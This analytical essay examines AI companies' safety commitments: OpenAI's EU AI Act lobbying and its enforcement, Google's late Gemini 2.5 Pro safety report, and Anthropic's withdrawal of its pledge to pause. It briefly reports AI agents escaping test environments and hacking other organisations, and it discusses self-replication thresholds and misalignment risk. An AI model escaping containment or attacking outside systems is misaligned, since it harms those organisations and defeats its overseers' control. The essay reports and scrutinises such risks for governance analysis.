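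In the same month as his testimony, Altman told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act, and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply. He later said the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI was much warmer about regulation in general than about the most comprehensive AI law it was likely to face. Until Perrigo's story, the public had heard plenty about OpenAI's support for regulation but knew little about what the company had asked for in private.

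### The law as adopted

Perrigo called the Parliament's version the "final text", though he added that another round of negotiations would follow. The Act that came into force in August 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models. Every developer of these models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. OpenAI's *EU AI Act* guidance for customers includes the company's own summaries.

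If a model poses a "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Under the Act as adopted, a model was presumed to pose such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, about 30 times as many as GPT-3 took.

OpenAI avoided the blanket high-risk label, but the Act still puts duties on developers as well as their customers. It kept both an exemption for systems that don't materially influence decisions and the disclosure rules that OpenAI had preferred to the amendment on human-sounding text.

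The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the EU has delayed most of its high-risk rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. OpenAI is therefore already subject to the general-purpose duties, but the high-risk duties it lobbied against in 2022 don't yet apply to anyone.

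Enforcement has barely begun. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff that July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, the Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped test environments over the summer and hacked other organisations.

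*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies but had still only sent them requests for information. The Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers accidents during a company's own tests. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's breach from a company blog post, 高 reported.

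OpenAI says it contributed to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and endorses it. Its *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) also calls for "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based" rules, roughly what the company wanted in 2022.

### Google's promises in Seoul

Google's dispute with British politicians was about voluntary commitments rather than a law. Google and 15 other organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. TIME and Fortune later wrongly said the summit was in February, but the UK government first published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May.

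The full text, in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains four promises that bear on the dispute:

- Companies will assess a model's risks before deploying it, and should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate" (paragraph I).
- They will be open with the public about how they do this, unless openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit (paragraph VII).
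- They will explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks (paragraph VIII).
- They will publicly report what their models can and can't do, and which uses are appropriate.

None of these promises has a deadline for publication, and Google did not promise to let the British government test its models before release. The companies agreed to share more detailed information with trusted bodies, including their home governments. Under the text's definition, Google's home government is the US government, even though Google DeepMind, the division that makes the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London.

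### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro developed over five months in 2025:

- **25 March:** Google released the model, labelled "experimental", without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests.
- **2 April:** Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".
- **3 April:** Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model lacked a report because it was an experimental release. Days earlier, Google had opened it to all of its free users.
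- **9 April:** Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, wrote that Google hadn't answered questions about whether British or American government testers had examined the model.
- **16 April:** Google published a short model card, 22 days after the release, with a brief section on safety tests.
- **28 April:** Google added a 17-page document with specific evaluations. It reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them.
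- **29 August:** PauseAI, which campaigns for a moratorium on the most advanced AI development, published an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians.

Much of this was public before the letter. Nolan and Kahn had reported the missing model card in April, and contrasted it with similar promises Google had made at the White House in 2023 and to the G7. PauseAI had protested outside DeepMind's London office in June with the same three demands it later put in the letter, according to PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025).

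PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) told DeepMind's chief executive that the release was "a troubling breach of trust". The signatories asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to say for each release which outsiders tested it and when. They include MPs, peers, bishops and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI's volunteers had emailed their MPs asking them to sign, so the letter is evidence of cross-party support for the campaign, not the finding of a parliamentary inquiry.

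TIME got the letter before publication. Its story lists Harry Booth as the reporter to contact, not Perrigo, so the credit is probably Booth's. Booth has been a Tarbell fellow, which Tarbell's critics might object to, but Fortune had already reported the main facts, and the most important new one came from Google itself. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, only after the release on 25 March.

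Google said it was keeping its promises. It said its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, "undergo rigorous safety checks", including by the British institute and other outside testers such as Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Doshi had said earlier that Google releases experimental models in a limited way, collects feedback, and publishes the results of its safety tests at the full launch.

That policy might be fair for a trial with a few thousand users, but Google had given this model to hundreds of millions. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, who signed the letter, compared Google to a car maker that asks the public for feedback when the brakes don't work. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since Google says it tested the model internally before release. But outsiders couldn't judge those tests until Google published them.

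### Did Google break its word?

PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* accuses the company of breaking paragraph I in spirit and paragraph VIII explicitly. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices closely, was unconvinced at first. He said Google had promised to report its models' capabilities but had not promised to do so on the day of release. He thought that whether it had broken its promise to assess risks before release depended on how one read the wording and on facts he couldn't recall. He also thought that most of the risk comes from companies using models internally, so public release is a poor moment to focus on, and that Meta and xAI were far worse at publishing safety tests.

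A defender of the letter pointed Stein-Perlman to PauseAI's detailed breakdown and to what Google had told TIME about the British institute. Stein-Perlman apologised for criticising the letter without reading everything, and agreed that on balance Google hadn't fully complied. He added that he might not care much about these particular commitments.

Stein-Perlman's point about timing still seems right. A strict deadline on release day could also lead companies to rush their tests, and a delay of three or five weeks matters less if the tests were good. The complaint that the British institute got access late is more serious, because testers who receive a model after the public does can't warn anyone before its release. But paragraph I says only that companies should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which gives Google a lot of discretion.

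The case is strongest on paragraph VIII. The words "if at all" allow a company to answer that no outsiders were involved, but Google did not answer when Fortune asked directly. Google named some of its testers only in August, five months after the release.

Other companies had similar lapses. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and by the time of the letter xAI had published none for Grok 4, released in July. Joseph Miller, PauseAI's British director, told TIME that the group had chosen Google because DeepMind was nearby. Problems with early access predated the Seoul promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report that three of the four major developers that had agreed to pre-release testing in 2023 had yet to give the British institute access.

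Miller wanted "real regulation" instead of company pledges. During the 2024 election campaign, Peter Kyle, who went on to become Britain's technology secretary, said he would require leading AI companies to share their safety tests, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for an AI law. In July 2026 Hassabis himself called on the United States to create a watchdog with the power to screen the most advanced models and coordinate a slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

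## Catastrophic risk and Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

In March 2024, Perrigo reported on a plan for a much more powerful American watchdog than the one Hassabis called for more than two years later. The US State Department had commissioned the work in 2022, under a $250,000 contract, from Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs government employees on AI. Gladstone warned that people could turn advanced AI into a weapon or lose control of it, and that the worst outcome was human extinction.

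Its main proposal was to outlaw training any model with more than a set amount of computing power. A new federal agency would choose the limit, perhaps just above what OpenAI had needed for GPT-4. Developers of somewhat smaller models would need the government's permission to train and release them. Gladstone also wanted officials to consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), with prison as a possible penalty.

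Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Perrigo that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the cap. The agency would also have to keep lowering the cap, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power. The State Department paid for the report, but a disclaimer said it didn't represent the department's views.

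The report was based on conversations with more than 200 people, including officials, outside experts and staff at the leading AI companies. In a second story, Perrigo reported that some company staff had privately put the chance of an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" during 2024 at between 4% and 20%. Gladstone warned that these estimates were informal and probably biased. No such incident happened that year, but this is only weak evidence against the estimates, since even the highest made an incident unlikely.

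On 22 May 2025, Perrigo reported that Anthropic was releasing its new model, Claude Opus 4, under stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. He had firmer evidence for this story, from the company's own tests and an interview with its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan. In one trial, people drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who could use Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet.

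That is better evidence than a range of guesses, but the trial was small, and a good plan on paper is far from a working weapon. Anthropic wasn't sure that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need the safeguards, but applied them because its policy required caution in such cases.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

That policy was the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which Anthropic (2023) introduced that September. It defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by an AI model. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

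Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to add much risk. A model would reach level 3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already did, or if it could complete half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and survive without human help.

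Anthropic promised to test for warning signs during training. Before training a level 3 model, it needed security good enough to stop most thieves from stealing the weights. Before releasing one, it needed strong protections against misuse, and expert testers had to look for catastrophic risks and find none. Anthropic would pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures".

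When Perrigo broke the news that Anthropic had dropped this promise, he described it as a commitment never to train an AI system unless the company could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. This is somewhat stronger than the 2023 text, which let Anthropic keep training models below the next threshold and required particular safeguards rather than a guarantee. But "in advance" is fair, since the security had to be in place before training. His paraphrase is closer to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in which the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels".

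The first version also had an escape clause, which allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, the second version made this exception much broader by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protections.

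Few people outside the field would have known about the footnote. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic had told the British government that the commitment to pause was "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. Sarah Myers West, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a critic of the big technology companies, described the pledge much as Perrigo did, saying in the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* that if Anthropic believed its tools had outgrown its ability to control them, "they would stop building them".

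### The first signs of retreat

In May 2025, nine months before Perrigo's exclusive, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* accused the company of weakening its policy. It counted Anthropic among AI developers that were cutting corners, but conceded that the company had mostly avoided scandal until then.

The charge has some support in Anthropic's own words. In 2023, Anthropic promised to write the level 4 safeguards, which it had not yet written, before it reached level 3. It adopted level 3 protections for Opus 4 in May 2025, yet Williams and Freund say it never clearly defined the level 4 standards. Eight days before the Opus 4 release, Anthropic had also narrowed the level 3 security standard, so the company no longer had to stop some employees with privileged access from stealing a model. Neither change by itself made Opus 4 a catastrophe risk, but Anthropic was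 already less tightly bound than its public statements suggested, because it could edit its promises shortly before they applied.

### What changed in February 2026

Perrigo's exclusive, which TIME published on 24 February 2026, appeared on the day the third version of the policy took effect. The main changes were these:

| | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards lag behind abilities | Pause training or release, unless the escape clause applies | No general promise to pause |
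| Existing protections against biological misuse | Required | Still required |
| Security against theft by governments | Planned for more dangerous models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Account of overall risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Plans for better safeguards | Fixed safety levels | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals |

Perrigo reported that Anthropic would still delay development, but only if its leaders believed both that the company was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In the policy, Anthropic also promises to follow the stricter recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. According to Williams and Freund, the company used to start from strong safeguards and lower them if competitors fell short, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens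 them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

In a Risk Report, Anthropic has to explain why it thinks the benefits of training or releasing its models justify the risks. The report covers public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. The Roadmap sets goals for security, for controlling models' behaviour and for preventing misuse, and Anthropic grades its own progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes these goals as "not hard commitments".

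By 2 April, Anthropic had met two Roadmap goals. One required it only to launch ambitious security research projects, not to finish them. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in how the company is run, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. This partly addressed Williams and Freund's complaint that Anthropic would be grading its own homework.

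That October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed part of a Risk Report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low. But it thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

### Why Anthropic did it, and who objected

Kaplan gave Perrigo two main reasons for dropping the pledge. First, he saw little sense in making "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also reported. Second, the science of testing had turned out to be messier than Anthropic expected. The company had imagined clear thresholds, but by 2025 it could neither prove that a model was dangerous nor rule it out. Kaplan denied that Anthropic was making a U-turn or giving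 in to commercial pressure.

Williams and Freund add a third reason. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could require Anthropic to spend heavily on safeguards or stop, so it had an incentive not to admit it. Version 3.0 reduces that incentive by letting Anthropic acknowledge a high risk and continue. This may make its reports more honest, but it also removes the main consequence of an alarming result.

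Anthropic's denial that it made a U-turn is hard to accept. Its aims may not have changed, but it withdrew the promise it had singled out to a government. Its denial of commercial pressure is hard to test, because falling behind competitors would hurt both its safety research and its revenue.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, had seen a draft. He told Perrigo that the change was understandable and that he liked the emphasis on openness, but he took it as a sign that society wasn't ready for the catastrophic risks of AI. He also worried that without clear thresholds, the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Painter had some connection to the original policy, because METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, had advised Anthropic on it.

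Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and then warmed to it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't keep. They worried mainly that other companies would copy the weaker promises but not the new reports, and that Anthropic wasn't pushing hard enough for regulation if it really believed that no company could solve the problem alone.

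Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was less forgiving. He complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the broken promises when making important decisions. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defender of the original approach said that it had always depended on governments turning such policies into law, and that this now looked extremely unlikely. That is probably too gloomy, since Williams and Freund note that safety frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, though none of these laws restored the pledge to pause.

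### Anthropic's two messages

Perrigo wrote about the company again in May 2026, in *A Tale of Two Anthropics*. Within days, he had heard Anthropic encourage software developers to build faster with Claude and its co-founder Jack Clark warn about where the technology was heading. Perrigo wrote that the difference was "not nefarious, nor even surprising", because companies often tailor their messages, and Anthropic had been more open about the risks than its competitors. But hearing both messages so close together gave him "a profound sense of whiplash". He noted that the keynote speeches didn't mention Clark's predictions, which implied that machines would soon replace many of those developers.

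Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the campaign group Encode AI, made a harsher version of this point on X on 19 October. Anthropic had been circulating a draft AI bill in Congress that safety advocates considered too weak, and Calvin wrote that its response to them still missed the main issue. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the nine items on Calvin's list, which include deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the draft bill and the abandoned commitment to slow or stop.

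Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on X two days later with nine decisions that he said had cost the company money and made AI safer. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that the list included holding back the company's most powerful models and adopting strict biological safeguards, which competitors sometimes use as a selling point against Anthropic. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but until June gave them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Amodei thought the delay had probably used up much of Anthropic's lead of several months.

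He conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of Calvin's examples better, including the bill. According to Mowshowitz, he defended the changes to the RSP as necessary for flexibility. The costly decisions are evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety ahead of revenue. But they don't answer the complaint about the pledge, because Anthropic chose when to make those sacrifices, and the pledge was supposed to bind it even when it didn't want to make them.

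Early the next month, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an estimate that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before.

### The delays of November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

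Amodei still opposes a general pause, arguing that it isn't feasible and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies, and limit how fast companies can use AI to build better AI. His proposals are milder than Gladstone's, but they bring Anthropic closer to the campaign for regulation that Williams and Freund had asked for.

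Amodei also wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This sounds a lot like the old pledge, but he gives no threshold or test that outsiders could use to tell when Anthropic ought to stop.

### Would pausing alone help anybody?

Kaplan argued that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while others carried on. If careless developers are close behind, they will soon build the same thing with weaker safeguards, and Anthropic will have less money and influence for safety research. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave this some support in December 2026, estimating that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous AI abilities by a median of only two to three days.

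But a short delay by one company is weak evidence of what a long, publicly explained pause would do. Williams and Freund think such a pause would be a credible signal that the risks are serious and could push governments to act. Nobody knows whether it would. Governments might ignore the pause, or they might take it more seriously than another report because the company had given up billions of dollars.

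A pause also removes the risk from the models Anthropic would have built, because nobody could steal or misuse them. Anthropic accepted a similar principle in 2023, when it wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Under version 3.0, the company instead judges the risk to the world as a whole. That makes sense if Anthropic's absence would make the world less safe, but the company has an obvious interest in believing that it would.

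The Mythos delay suggests that one company holding back on its own can do some good. Anthropic's partners had about four months to use the model for defence before the public could get it. The advantage didn't last long, since Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. But a few months can be very useful to people trying to fix those flaws.

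Anthropic also had less need to drop the pledge in February than Kaplan implied. It admits in Version 3.0 that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses and reckless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". The escape clause already covered much of that situation. Kaplan was probably right that a long pause by one company alone would hurt that company and might fail, but this is a better argument for a narrow exception than for removing the general promise.

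Perrigo has since written about ways to make a joint slowdown possible. His June 2026 article, "Can the Cold War Teach Us How to Slow Down AI?", started from the problem that AI developers all race ahead because none trusts its rivals to slow down. In August, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) followed engineers working on technology that could let rivals check what happens inside each other's data centres, much as arms inspectors check compliance with a treaty. Anthropic's conditional promises need such checks, because without them the company would largely have to take its competitors' word that they were being careful too.
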